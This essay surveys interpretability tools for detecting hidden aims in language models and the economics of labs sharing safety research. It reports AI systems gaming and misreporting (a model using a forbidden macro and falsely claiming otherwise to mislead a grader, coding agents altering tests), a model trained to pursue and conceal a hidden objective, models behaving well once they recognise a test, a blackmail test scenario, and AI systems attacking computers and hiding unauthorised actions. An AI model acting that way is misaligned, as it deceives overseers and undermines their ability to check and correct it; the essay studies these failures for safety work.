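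In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a large set of sparse autoencoders and related tools for the Gemma 3 models. Anthropic open-sourced its circuit-tracing code in May 2025, which maps how components inside a model influence one another as the model produces an answer. Researchers who lack the hardware to run large open-weight models can use the National Deep Inference Fabric, a US government-funded project based at Northeastern University. It runs the models on shared computers and lets users read and change the models' activations remotely.

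All the trained tools in these collections are for models with public weights. A lab with a closed model can use the code and the lessons, but it has to train the tools itself.

### From small open models to frontier ones

Most outside researchers can study only open-weight models, usually small ones, so the value of their work to the leading labs depends on whether it carries over to much larger models. Upadhyay and colleagues, who work at the AI company Martian, think it does. In October 2025 they proposed that governments require every lab that releases a frontier model to also publish a small "analog" of it.

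The analog would have between 0.5% and 5% of the frontier model's parameters. The lab would train it on the same data and then train it further to imitate the larger model (distillation). The lab would have to publish the analog's weights under a permissive licence within one to three months of releasing the frontier model. Outsiders could then develop interpretability tools on the analog, and the lab could apply them to the frontier model.

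Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759, including $70,053 for 5,700 chip-hours of basic training. That looks too low if the analog has to learn from the same data. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token, so 5,700 hours on an H100 chip at a realistic speed would cover about 170 billion tokens. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, and basic training at that scale would cost roughly $6 million. A leading lab could still easily afford that, but the expense is not trivial.

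The evidence for transfer comes mainly from steering vectors, the directions used in activation steering. In one experiment that Upadhyay and colleagues describe, researchers planted a hidden trigger in a model with half a billion parameters and found a vector that suppressed the bad behaviour it caused. They then trained a small network to translate activations between models and used it to move the vector to two larger models, one of them from a different family. The trigger's success rate in the larger models fell from nearly 100% to under 5%. In a separate experiment, other researchers moved seven vectors from Llama models with 1 or 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion, where the vectors worked about as well as those made for that model. The computing time for the two experiments cost less than $80.

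These results show that the differences between models are not arbitrary and that a fairly simple translation can sometimes map one model's activations onto another's. But the larger model was at most about eight times the size of the smaller one, whereas the permitted analogs would be 20 to 200 times smaller than their frontier models. Fitting the translation also requires activations from both models, so only the lab could carry out this last step. The same is true of newer systems that train one model to describe activations and then add a small adapter for each further model, as researchers have done across the Llama, Gemma, Yi and Qwen families.

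NLAs and the J-lens work on both small open-weight models and Claude, so the general approach carries over across model sizes, but the details carry over less reliably. The released NLAs worked well on fine-tuned copies of the three smaller models but less well on copies of the largest. The R-lens gave no benefit on the smallest models and helps most at large scale, so someone who tried it only on the smallest might have dropped the idea.

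An analog might also lack the fault that an auditor is looking for. Distillation teaches the small model to copy the large one's outputs, and a concealed aim may leave almost no trace in those. Even if the aim carried over, the small model might not be capable enough to pursue or hide it in the same way. Analogs are therefore better suited to developing tools than to ruling out faults in a particular frontier model. A lab could measure how useful they are for developing tools by planting known faults in a frontier model, distilling it, and counting how many faults a tool finds in each model.

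## Has any interpretability tool yet proved good enough?

An interpretability tool that runs on every developer's models offers little protection if it misses most of what it should find. To be the breakthrough that the best-shot view needs, a tool would have to find dangerous behaviour that tests of outputs miss, do so on the newest models, and have known error rates. No published tool meets all three requirements. Several meet some of them, and labs have used these tools to learn things about their own models that testing alone had not revealed.

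### Why error rates matter

A detection tool can miss a bad model or raise a false alarm about a sound one. Suppose one model in a hundred has a hidden aim, and a tool catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of sound models. Among 10,000 models it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 495. Only about 15% of the alarms would be real, and a developer facing a release deadline would soon start dismissing them. A clean result would be more useful, because a model that passed would have about a 0.1% chance of having a hidden aim, down from 1%.

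That reassurance depends on the 90% figure, which is hard to establish. Nobody knows which ordinary models have hidden aims, so researchers plant aims in models and see whether a tool finds them. If the tool finds all *n* planted aims, its true miss rate *m* could still, at the usual 95% level of confidence, be as high as the value that solves

(1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05

If a tool finds all ten aims that researchers planted, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 planted aims with no misses. Planted aims may also be easier to find than ones that arise by accident.

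Few such measurements exist. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), an introduction by the UK government's AI Security Institute to overseeing AI systems, says that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

### The 2025 auditing game

In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to pursue a secret objective, then challenged four teams to find it without telling them how the model was trained.

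The objective was to please reward models, which score answers during training from human feedback, even where their scores are mistaken. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the model, describe two stages of training. In the first, the original researchers trained it on invented documents about a supposed University of Oxford paper that listed 52 odd preferences shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, but others, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor, were not. In the second stage, the researchers trained the model to act on 47 of the 52 preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. The model then also acted on preferences left out of the second stage, which suggests that it had learned a general objective and not just a set of habits.

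Three of the teams could inspect the model's weights and search its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the answers, and it did not find the objective.

This is good evidence that deeper access helps, but weaker evidence that interpretability does. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke odd behaviour, and searches of the training data. When the researchers compared techniques afterwards, searching the training data by meaning proved a strong method on its own, since an investigator who finds the invented Oxford documents has more or less found the answer.

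Trenton Bricken and others at Anthropic later replaced the human teams with an AI agent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that the agent could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the target model, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained without those documents. The sparse autoencoder may therefore have been little more than an indirect way to search for incriminating text, which a lab can do directly. A new tool would be most valuable for finding an aim that no document describes.

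### Natural language autoencoders in the same game

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in words, made some progress on that harder problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA and a sparse autoencoder on general text that did not include the invented documents. They gave various combinations of these tools to an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They chose that model because it did not know about the 2025 game. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the agent's reports. The agent won only if its report established that the target knew its habits matched documented errors in reward models. The percentages below come from Anthropic's summary of the results.

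| Training data the agent could search | Result without an NLA | Result with an NLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | Won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools | Won 12–15% of the time |
| Only the first stage, which held the invented documents | Search alone did well | No improvement |
| All of it | Won less often than with an NLA | Won more often |

In a typical successful run without training data, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA on the answer, and read descriptions that mentioned "known reward model biases". The sparse autoencoder revealed individual habits, such as the one about chocolate, but not the idea that connected them.

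A success rate of 12–15% is at least four times the baseline, but more than five in six investigations still fail. If the lab ran the audit ten times independently, the chance of at least one success would be 72–80% (1 − 0.88¹⁰ ≈ 0.72 and 1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.80). Most of the ten reports would still be wrong or incomplete, so the lab would need another way to decide which one to believe.

The set-up also helped the NLA in ways that a real audit might not. Earlier work had shown which layer of this model held information about reward models, and the researchers trained the NLA on that layer. They also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals. The change was reasonable, because they had found that the old rules undervalued such evidence, but it favoured tools that supply it. Every run used the same faulty model, so the experiment gives no false-alarm rate,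 and a different hidden aim might have been easier or harder to find.

### What NLAs found in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic also used NLAs before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, its leading model in early 2026. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation where the model switched to Russian, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the switch, and before the user brought up vodka, the most obvious cue. Across five such conversations, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model later used and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

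This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They looked for such examples and found them.

In another case, testers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged a calculation tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it used the tool. A separate method, which traces how internal components influence an answer, supported this.

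The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the point where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the mismatch and had not planned to deceive. Their conclusion is sensible, but a more suspicious investigator could have used the same descriptions to support a more alarming one.

In both cases the fault was visible in the model's outputs, and the NLA helped explain it. Such explanations are valuable because a lab can correct bad training data once it knows about it, but explaining a visible fault is a lesser achievement than finding a danger nobody had noticed.

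An example from the later Claude Mythos Preview comes closer. During training, the model was told to complete a task without macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it had not. The NLA's descriptions mentioned a grader and described the line as a way to mislead it, although the model had written nothing about either. Anyone who compared the code with the instructions could have caught the broken rule, but the model's outputs did not show why it made the false statement.

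Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether a model uses the information an NLA describes. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number in a prompt that also indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the NLA's description so that even numbers earned a penalty, converted the edit into a change in the model's activations, and applied it. This made the model give odd numbers more often than a random change of the same kind did. So the description had captured something that affected the answer, at least in this artificial setting.

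NLAs tend to invent details, and other descriptions contained some. One, produced from a rhyme about a carrot, quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Anthropic therefore uses NLAs mainly to suggest explanations, which its researchers then try to confirm by other means.

### Models that recognise a test

Tests of behaviour are least informative when a model behaves well because it has recognised the test. This happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, when Anthropic's existing alignment tests found no misbehaviour, a suspiciously large improvement.

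*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), a post by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, describes an experiment by Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic. Lindsey's team compared a model's activations on a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with being tested. When they subtracted that direction from the activations, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

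This is probably the best published example of interpretability exposing bad behaviour in a leading model that output tests had missed. But altering activations can have side effects, and the DeepMind team acknowledges that it is hard to verify that a change in behaviour came from removing the model's awareness of the test.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to estimate how often Opus 4.6 recognised a test without mentioning it. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's answers in each transcript and produced a description for each token. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if a grading model judged that any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Two researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and found 97% agreement with the grading model.

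One test checks whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files. In 16% of these transcripts, the NLA indicated that the model suspected it was being tested, although the model never wrote this. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems, and under 1% in ordinary conversations that users had let Anthropic use for training. The figure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test.

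Nobody can observe directly whether a model has recognised that it is being tested, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved as expected. On all six evaluations they tried, it rose when they shifted the model's activations towards "being tested" and fell when they shifted them away. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real use, the measure fell or stayed the same on every one, though several of the falls were small enough to be due to chance.

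These checks make it likely that the NLA detects something real, but they don't measure how often it is wrong. The researchers took 4% as a rough false-alarm rate because the NLA flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from coding sessions inside Anthropic. Both sessions were about designing tests, so the mistakes were understandable. But with only 50 transcripts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. A transcript counts as flagged if any one of 50 descriptions mentions a test, which magnifies small errors. If the grading model wrongly flagged 1% of descriptions, independently of one another, it would flag 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%, of the transcripts that should not be flagged.

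The NLA also missed suspicions that the model had put in writing. In one simulation, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. The model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test. The NLA detected this awareness less often than it appeared in the text, so an overseer would have learned more on this test by reading what the model wrote. Part of the gap is explained by the small sample, which was fifty tokens from an answer several thousand tokens long. But even when the researchers looked at tokens right next to the written suspicion, the NLA's descriptions did not mention it.

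### Why Google DeepMind changed direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on that team reported that the tool did worse than simple linear probes at a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The detectors had to work on prompts unlike their training examples, as they would in real use. Because probes also take very little compute to run, the team cut back its basic research on sparse autoencoders.

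Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested sparse autoencoders under conditions that make detection hard, such as scarce examples and wrong labels. They sometimes beat ordinary methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of those methods brought no consistent improvement. They also looked promising for spotting poor-quality data and misleading patterns, but simple methods achieved similar results. The study shares two authors with DeepMind's, so it is not fully independent confirmation.

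In December 2025 the DeepMind team announced a wider change. It had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering of neural networks and had adopted "pragmatic interpretability", which starts from a safety problem and tries the simplest method first. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives several reasons:

- Progress towards full understanding had disappointed the team, both in its own work and in other people's.
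- Newer models showed faults worth studying directly, such as cheating on tasks and recognising tests.
- Most existing techniques struggled with large models that act over many steps and write out long chains of reasoning.
- Sparse autoencoders still rebuilt activations with significant errors, which showed no sign of going away.

The team also blamed its measure of success. It had scored sparse autoencoders on how accurately they rebuilt activations with few components, but later found that this revealed little about their usefulness. It now sets itself practical tasks, such as finding the hidden goal of a specially trained model. Even these can mislead. In the post's example, a lie detector that catches only explicit thoughts of lying would do very well on a benchmark but fail against strategic deception.

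The team still considers sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, but it prefers simpler tools once researchers know what they want to detect. Neel Nanda told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he had become "a big convert to probes", a technique he called boring but effective.

Some readers thought the team was giving up on research that produces breakthroughs. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that researchers can seldom predict the uses of a great discovery, citing Newton and Darwin. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps. If the first commenter is right, labs that fund only work with a clear practical benefit will get better tools in the short term but may miss the single large advance that supporters of the best-shot view hope for.

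A few researchers think full understanding is closer than DeepMind's experience suggests. Networks seemed hard to interpret because many neurons responded to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in model size or training data.

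Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also from Goodfire, reports that neurons in language models also behave predictably and can be described briefly. If these results hold up, researchers may not need sparse autoencoders to untangle a network before they study it. But Cammarata presents the idea as a working hypothesis, and a description of each neuron would not by itself reveal an aim that depended on thousands of them.

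### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

A year after DeepMind, Anthropic described a similar shift. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, that the team used to work mainly towards fully understanding how neural networks work. It now focuses on research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, because Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability to understand misbehaviour, catch it as it happens and predict the effects of training.

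Part of that work is to improve, evaluate and deploy white-box monitors, which read a model's activations. Anthropic's documented use of NLAs has been in pre-release audits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues judge that NLAs take too much compute to run on everything a model writes during training, though simpler tools such as probes might need little enough.

The need for such monitors is growing because the main alternative, checking a model's written reasoning, may be getting weaker. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can scan it for signs of bad intentions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommended this alongside other safety methods, but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and that future models might not reason so openly.

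Lindsey gives two signs that the warning was justified. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. An overseer who reads only a model's text misses the work it does internally.

Labs also need interpretability to investigate accidents. Lindsey mentions AI systems that have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up actions they had no permission to take. Investigators can spend days working out what was going on inside the model at the time and check each finding several ways, so a tool with a high error rate can still help them. There is no time for such checks when a monitor has to stop an attack in progress.

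### Amodei's goal and Nanda's doubts

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay, Amodei set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Amodei hoped that looking inside models might let developers identify a model's dangerous knowledge and systematically block jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Without that, developers learn of each jailbreak only when someone happens to find it.

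A few weeks later, Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, predicted that current research would not produce highly reliable ways to check superintelligent systems, whether through interpretability or anything else. Nanda still wanted labs to invest in interpretability as one of several layers of defence, along with methods such as training a model to be more forthcoming and setting traps in which it might reveal its intentions. Nanda also objected that people dismiss tests of behaviour as unreliable without holding interpretability to the same standard.

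The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Amodei's goal was detecting most problems in models that were then about two years away, while Nanda's prediction was about high reliability in systems far beyond human ability. A tool that caught four-fifths of the faults in next year's models could meet Amodei's goal without contradicting Nanda's prediction.

By December 2026, interpretability had not met Amodei's goal. The best published result on a planted objective was a win rate of 12–15% without training data, and Anthropic's researchers still tried to confirm an NLA's findings by other methods before fully trusting them. This was real progress since April 2025, when nobody had published an NLA or shown that an agent could read a planted objective from activations without the training data. The remaining gap is large, but tools have sometimes improved within months, as the Jacobian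 lens did, and there is still time if "by 2027" means by the end of that year.

Nanda's view has held up better so far. DeepMind and Anthropic have both turned from full explanation towards tools that help with particular safety problems. Nobody can confirm the prediction yet, because superintelligent systems don't exist. It could also become less persuasive if Cammarata's findings extend to complete explanations of what large models do.

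### If progress comes from many partial tools

When several imperfect tools work together, the best one no longer sets the level of protection. Suppose three labs each publish a tool, and the tools catch 30%, 40% and 50% of hidden aims. The best-shot rule gives a total of 50%. But if the tools miss different cases, independently of one another, a developer that runs all three will catch

1 − (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5) = 79%

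If the two weaker tools catch only cases that the strongest one also catches, the total stays at 50%. So a follower's tool is worth more the less it overlaps with the leader's. The Opus 4.6 results suggest that the overlap can be small. On the destructive-coding test, the NLA found signs of awareness that were missing from the written text, while on the blackmail test the text contained suspicions that the NLA missed.

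A funder should therefore support methods that are likely to fail in different ways, even if some are weaker than the leading lab's. Reports of failure are useful too. DeepMind published its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, which gave other labs a reason to try probes first because they take little compute.

A set of partial tools is harder to adopt than a single breakthrough. A developer has to run and maintain all of them, and a careless one has more chances to skip something. False alarms also add up. If each of the three tools wrongly flags 5% of sound models, again independently, together they will wrongly flag about 14%.

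A monitor that works on this year's models may also work less well on next year's, as seems to be happening with written reasoning. Interpretability tools may therefore need yearly updates, like the flu vaccine, rather than staying useful for decades, like the recipe for the polio vaccine. Other developers would then depend on the leading labs to keep releasing new methods, along with measurements of how often those methods fail.

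Each tool could still be a best-shot good, since one lab can invent it and the rest can copy it. But in the example, the other developers' detection rate drops from 79% to 58% if the lab with the strongest tool withholds it, or to 70% if the lab with the weakest tool does. Under a pure best-shot rule, withholding the weakest tool would not lower the rate.

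## Why labs publish or withhold safety research

If developers need several partial tools, they need several labs to build and share them. Each lab first decides how much to spend on research and then, if the research succeeds, whether to share the result. A lab might spend generously on research and still withhold what it finds.

### Who pays for the discovery

A simple model of the spending decision comes from the economist Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. Varian had in mind programmers and administrators who keep a computer system running, but the model suits labs too. Each lab *i* puts in effort *x*ᵢ at a cost of *c* per unit. The chance of success, *P*, depends on the largest effort, and success is worth *v* to each lab. Lab *i* therefore tries to maximise

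*v* · *P*(max(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)) − *c* · *x*ᵢ

Suppose there are three identical labs, with *v* = 10, *c* = 1 and *P*(*x*) = 1 − e^(−*x*), so each further unit of effort raises the chance of success by less than the one before. A lab that expects no effort from the others keeps adding its own until the expected gain per extra unit, 10e^(−*x*), falls to *c*. This happens at *x* = 2.30.

The other two labs then do nothing. Any effort below 2.30 would be wasted, and a lab that wanted to go further would have to start from zero. If the three labs could agree on the best effort for the group, they would count all three benefits and solve 30e^(−*x*) = 1 instead.

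| | Supplier's effort | Chance of success | Supplier's payoff | Each free rider's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lab acts in its own interest | 2.30 | 90% | 6.7 | 9.0 |
| Best for the three together | 3.40 | 96.7% | 6.3 | 9.7 |

Left to itself, the lab stops too early, which makes failure three times as likely as it should be. The gap widens when people outside the industry also benefit. If their stake were worth 970, the ideal effort would be 6.91, three times what the lab would choose, and the chance of failure would be 0.1% instead of 10%.

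Each lab would also rather be a free rider, which gives it 9.0, than the supplier, which gives it 6.7. Suppose each lab must choose between a project of size 2.30 and no project, without knowing what the others will do. In the equilibrium where all three follow the same strategy, each lab holds back about half the time, and there is a 13% chance that nobody starts the project.

The lab that values a safety breakthrough most is not necessarily the one that does the research. Varian treats the best-shot rule as equivalent to summation, under which the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost supplies all the effort. But the two rules differ if a less motivated lab is already working on the problem. Suppose, measuring effort and benefit in the same units, that success is worth 10 to lab A and 5 to lab B, and that B is supplying its preferred effort of 1.61, which gives an 80% chance of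 success. Under summation, A would add 0.69 to bring the total to 2.30, because this would raise its expected benefit by 1. Under the best-shot rule, A would have to supply the full 2.30 itself for the same gain, so it leaves the work to B. In this example, A would leave the work to any lab that valued success at a little over 3, even though the chance of success would then be only 67%.

A could bring this about by acting first. Varian points out that when parties act in turn, the first can sometimes decline to contribute and leave the second to contribute alone. If A publicly disbanded its interpretability team, B might carry on alone. A's payoff would then rise from 6.7 to 8.0, but the chance of success would fall from 90% to 80%.

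Both Anthropic and Google DeepMind fund interpretability research, contrary to the prediction of a single supplier. One reason is that nobody knows which approach will work, so a second effort can succeed where the largest one fails. Another is that a lab gets some benefits only from its own team. For instance, a rival without access to Claude Opus 4.6 could not have used NLAs to find the bad training examples behind the model's language switching. The more of *v* that depends on in-house skill, the less tempted a lab is to wait for others to do the research.

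### Free riding in experiments

In most experiments on public goods, people free ride less than standard theory predicts. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* (working paper 1987, journal article 1989), Harrison and Hirshleifer suggested that the assumption that contributions add up might partly explain this. They had people contribute to a shared good whose level was set by the sum of the contributions, the smallest contribution (weakest link) or the largest (best shot). In one version participants moved in turn, and in the other they submitted sealed bids without seeing anyone else's choice.

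When people moved in turn, the results strongly confirmed the theory. Free riding was least common under the weakest-link rule and most common under the best-shot rule. With sealed bids, participants got only part of the way to the outcome that the theory treats as ideal. This is understandable, because under the best-shot rule two people who cannot see each other's bids may both contribute or both hold back. Labs are between these two cases, because they can see one another's papers and job advertisements but not their unpublished projects.

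People may exploit the first move less ruthlessly than Varian's earlier model predicts. *Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods* (Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues, 2009) tested the model with pairs of people whose contributions were added together. In one set-up, total contributions were lower when the two moved in turn, as the model predicts. But the two contributed less unequally than it predicts, and those who moved first did not gain the predicted advantage. A lab that cut its own research in the hope that a rival would fill the gap might be disappointed too, although a company may bargain harder than a person in an experiment.

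### What a lab gains and loses by publishing

Varian's model leaves out the decision to release a discovery. The discoverer of an interpretability tool can gain from releasing it in several ways:

- Rivals have fewer accidents, which protects the discoverer from the damage an accident would do and from the loss of public trust that would follow.
- Customers, officials and journalists come to think of it as a careful company.
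- Researchers who want credit for their work are more willing to join and stay.
- Outsiders find mistakes and improve the tool, as they did with the Jacobian lens.
- Regulators may build their rules around a method that the discoverer already uses.

Publishing also has a price:

- The discoverer gives up any advantage that the tool gave its products.
- Rivals may use the findings to build more capable models.
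- The work may reveal faults in the discoverer's own models.
- Researchers spend weeks writing papers and cleaning up code when they could be doing something else.

Let *m* be the number of rivals, *a* the chance that each adopts the tool, *d* the amount by which the tool lowers a rival's yearly chance of an accident, and *H* the loss that such an accident would cause the discoverer. If *B* stands for the other gains over the year and *L* for the losses, publishing pays when

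*m* · *a* · *d* · *H* + *B* > *L*

Suppose a lab discovers a safety tool and has four rivals. If it publishes the tool, each rival has a 40% chance of adopting it, which would lower that rival's yearly risk of an accident by one percentage point. An accident at any rival would cost the discoverer $5 billion, so its expected saving from publishing is 4 × 0.4 × 0.01 × $5 billion, or $80 million. If publishing costs the lab $150 million, it will publish only if reputation, hiring and the other gains are worth at least $70 million. But if each accident would cost society $100 billion, publishing would save society an expected $1.6 billion, more than ten times what it costs the lab. These figures are invented, but in general a lab that counts only its own losses from a rival's accident will withhold some tools that it ought to publish.

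A lab can also delay publication. A secret method loses commercial value as competitors catch up, but the lab may still get much of the reputational gain from publishing six months later. So a profit-seeking lab will often prefer a delay to permanent secrecy. The delay harms those who would have used the tool in the meantime.

### Safety hoarding and the argument against it

*On closed-door AI safety research*, a LessWrong post, calls withholding important safety research for commercial reasons "safety hoarding". Its author is confident that leading labs keep some safety research internal, but much less sure why. The post suggests several motives besides those listed above. A lab may want to be "the only safe lab" when it sells to companies that need reliable models. It may expect stricter laws and hope to comply before its rivals can. Or it may have found a safety method it considers too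 expensive to use, and want to avoid questions about why it doesn't use it.

The post attributes most unpublished work to more mundane causes. Labs are busy, their researchers put internal use first, and much useful safety engineering is too incremental for a paper. From outside, these cases look the same as hoarding and have some of the same effects. Other labs repeat the work, and independent researchers have to guess which problems the labs have already solved. They may neglect an obvious problem because they assume somebody inside a lab is working on it.

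The self-driving car industry provides a precedent. The post cites interviews by Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) with people in the industry, who were reluctant to share crash data because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive edge. One called data "the new gold", since the first company to develop a solution would reach the market first. As the post observes, these companies may be barred from putting cars on the road until they can show that the cars are safe, so safety knowledge is close to being the product. AI labs mostly face no such condition. If governments began to require an interpretability audit before release, labs would have more reason to keep their better tools to themselves.

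There is an argument for the opposite prediction, that labs should share safety research readily and guard capability research, because a rival's dangerous model can lose them business. If ChatGPT cannot solve a client's problem, Anthropic can win the client by showing that Claude can. But if ChatGPT blackmails a client, Anthropic would struggle to prove that Claude was any safer, because such failures are so rare, and the client might give up on AI altogether. By the same reasoning, labs should also spend too little on safety, because part of the benefit goes to competitors.

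The weakness in this argument is that customers can see some kinds of safety. A client can test in an afternoon whether a model refuses reasonable requests, or whether a coding agent cheats by altering the tests it is supposed to pass. A lab that fixes these faults has a better product and a reason to keep the fix to itself. Labs have less reason to withhold methods that reduce catastrophic risk. A client who chooses the safer supplier bears almost all the inconvenience of that choice but gets a tiny share of the benefit to humanity, so few clients will pay for this kind of safety, and a lab loses few sales by sharing the method.

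The two accounts therefore describe different research. Labs have the most reason to withhold methods that make everyday products more dependable. They have the least reason to withhold methods for preventing rare disasters, but also little commercial reason to look for them. Interpretability tools include both kinds. A probe that filters harmful outputs as a model writes them is a product feature, while an NLA that helps an auditor look for a model's hidden aim has little to do with sales.

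Customers can't check a secret safety method, so a lab that hopes to be known as the only safe one has to tell them something about it. The lab can publish impressive results but leave out the code or details a competitor would need. Counting papers would miss this kind of withholding.

### Five things that favour cooperation

Labs may share more if they expect others to do the same. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, asked when AI companies would keep spending enough on safety even though each could move faster by spending less. They define cooperation as maintaining that spending while still competing on products. Sharing safety research has the same structure, because a lab that shares loses something if its rivals use the research and share nothing in return.

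In their model, a company believes with probability *p* that the other will cooperate. It cooperates itself if

*p* · *a* + (1 − *p*) · *b* > *p* · *c* + (1 − *p*) · *d*

Here *a* is its payoff if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if only the other does, and *d* if neither does. Each of the five factors changes one number in the rule: high trust means *p* is larger, shared upside means *a* is larger, low exposure means *b* is less bad, low advantage means *c* is smaller, and shared downside means *d* is worse. The next table applies the rule to sharing, with invented payoffs. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

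| Situation | Both share (*a*) | Only this lab shares (*b*) | Only the rival shares (*c*) | Neither shares (*d*) | Trust needed before sharing pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 6 | 1 | 7 | 3 | No amount is enough |
| Low advantage | 6 | 1 | 5 | 3 | More than 67% |
| Low exposure | 6 | 2 | 5 | 3 | More than 50% |
| Shared downside | 6 | 2 | 5 | 2 | Any at all |

A greater shared upside would help as well. With *a* at 7 in the second row, the trust needed falls from 67% to 50%.

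OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) gives examples of cooperation in other industries. Makers of USB connectors gain nothing by departing from the standard, because their connectors would not fit. Electronics companies had to switch to lead-free solder to sell in the European Union, so a company that complied had little to fear from one that did not. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear industry set up and paid for its own inspection body, because one operator's failure had damaged the whole industry.

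A lab probably gains little competitive advantage by withholding interpretability tools, since most of them do little for sales. The risk of publishing a result depends on how much it would help rivals build more capable models. All labs stand to lose a lot from a disaster at any one of them if it would turn the public against the others too. But labs have difficulty trusting each other, because each can see what its rivals publish but not what they withhold. A lab therefore cannot easily tell whether a rival is sharing its own research or only benefiting from what others share.

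Askell and colleagues add that closely matched competitors find it harder to cooperate, because a small advantage can change who leads. Companies that deal with each other repeatedly find it easier, because each can return favours or withhold them. The exchange between Anthropic and Google DeepMind researchers over the Jacobian lens is a small example of such favours.

### The tools that labs released and the ones they kept

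Labs released a good deal of interpretability work in 2025 and 2026. Anthropic published its circuit-tracing code, the training code for NLAs and two versions of the Jacobian lens. Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope 2. None of these would obviously win a customer from a competitor, so their release fits the argument that labs share work that doesn't help them sell their products.

OpenAI's clearest contribution to shared tools is a set of datasets and reference code for measuring how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, though some of the tests depend on private or restricted data. OpenAI said it wanted other developers to report the same measurements, and it added results for several of its own older models, back to o3. These measurements can become a common standard only if other developers adopt them, so OpenAI gains more by releasing the tools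 than by withholding them.

Meta helped in another way, by publishing the weights of its Llama models, which outsiders used to develop tools. In January 2025, for example, Goodfire announced free sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. Anthropic later trained one of its public NLAs on Llama 3.3 70B. Open weights do not show what Meta's own safety staff have found, or whether Meta checks its models with such tools.

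Most of what the labs kept private was tied to their own products, such as Anthropic's NLAs for Claude. Any lab with a closed model would have the same strong reason to keep its NLAs private, since they are modified copies of the model.

How long a lab waits to publish is a better test of hoarding than what it has published. Anthropic was using NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before that model came out in early 2026, but it didn't publish the method until 7 May, so other labs went without it for some months. Part of that time must have gone into experiments and writing, and nothing suggests that Anthropic held the work back for commercial gain. But the best open-weight models are only three to ten months behind the leaders, so even an innocent delay uses up much of the time a tool has to spread before those models catch up. Delay was much less of a problem with the Jacobian lens, because outsiders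 had reproduced some of the results before Anthropic announced it.

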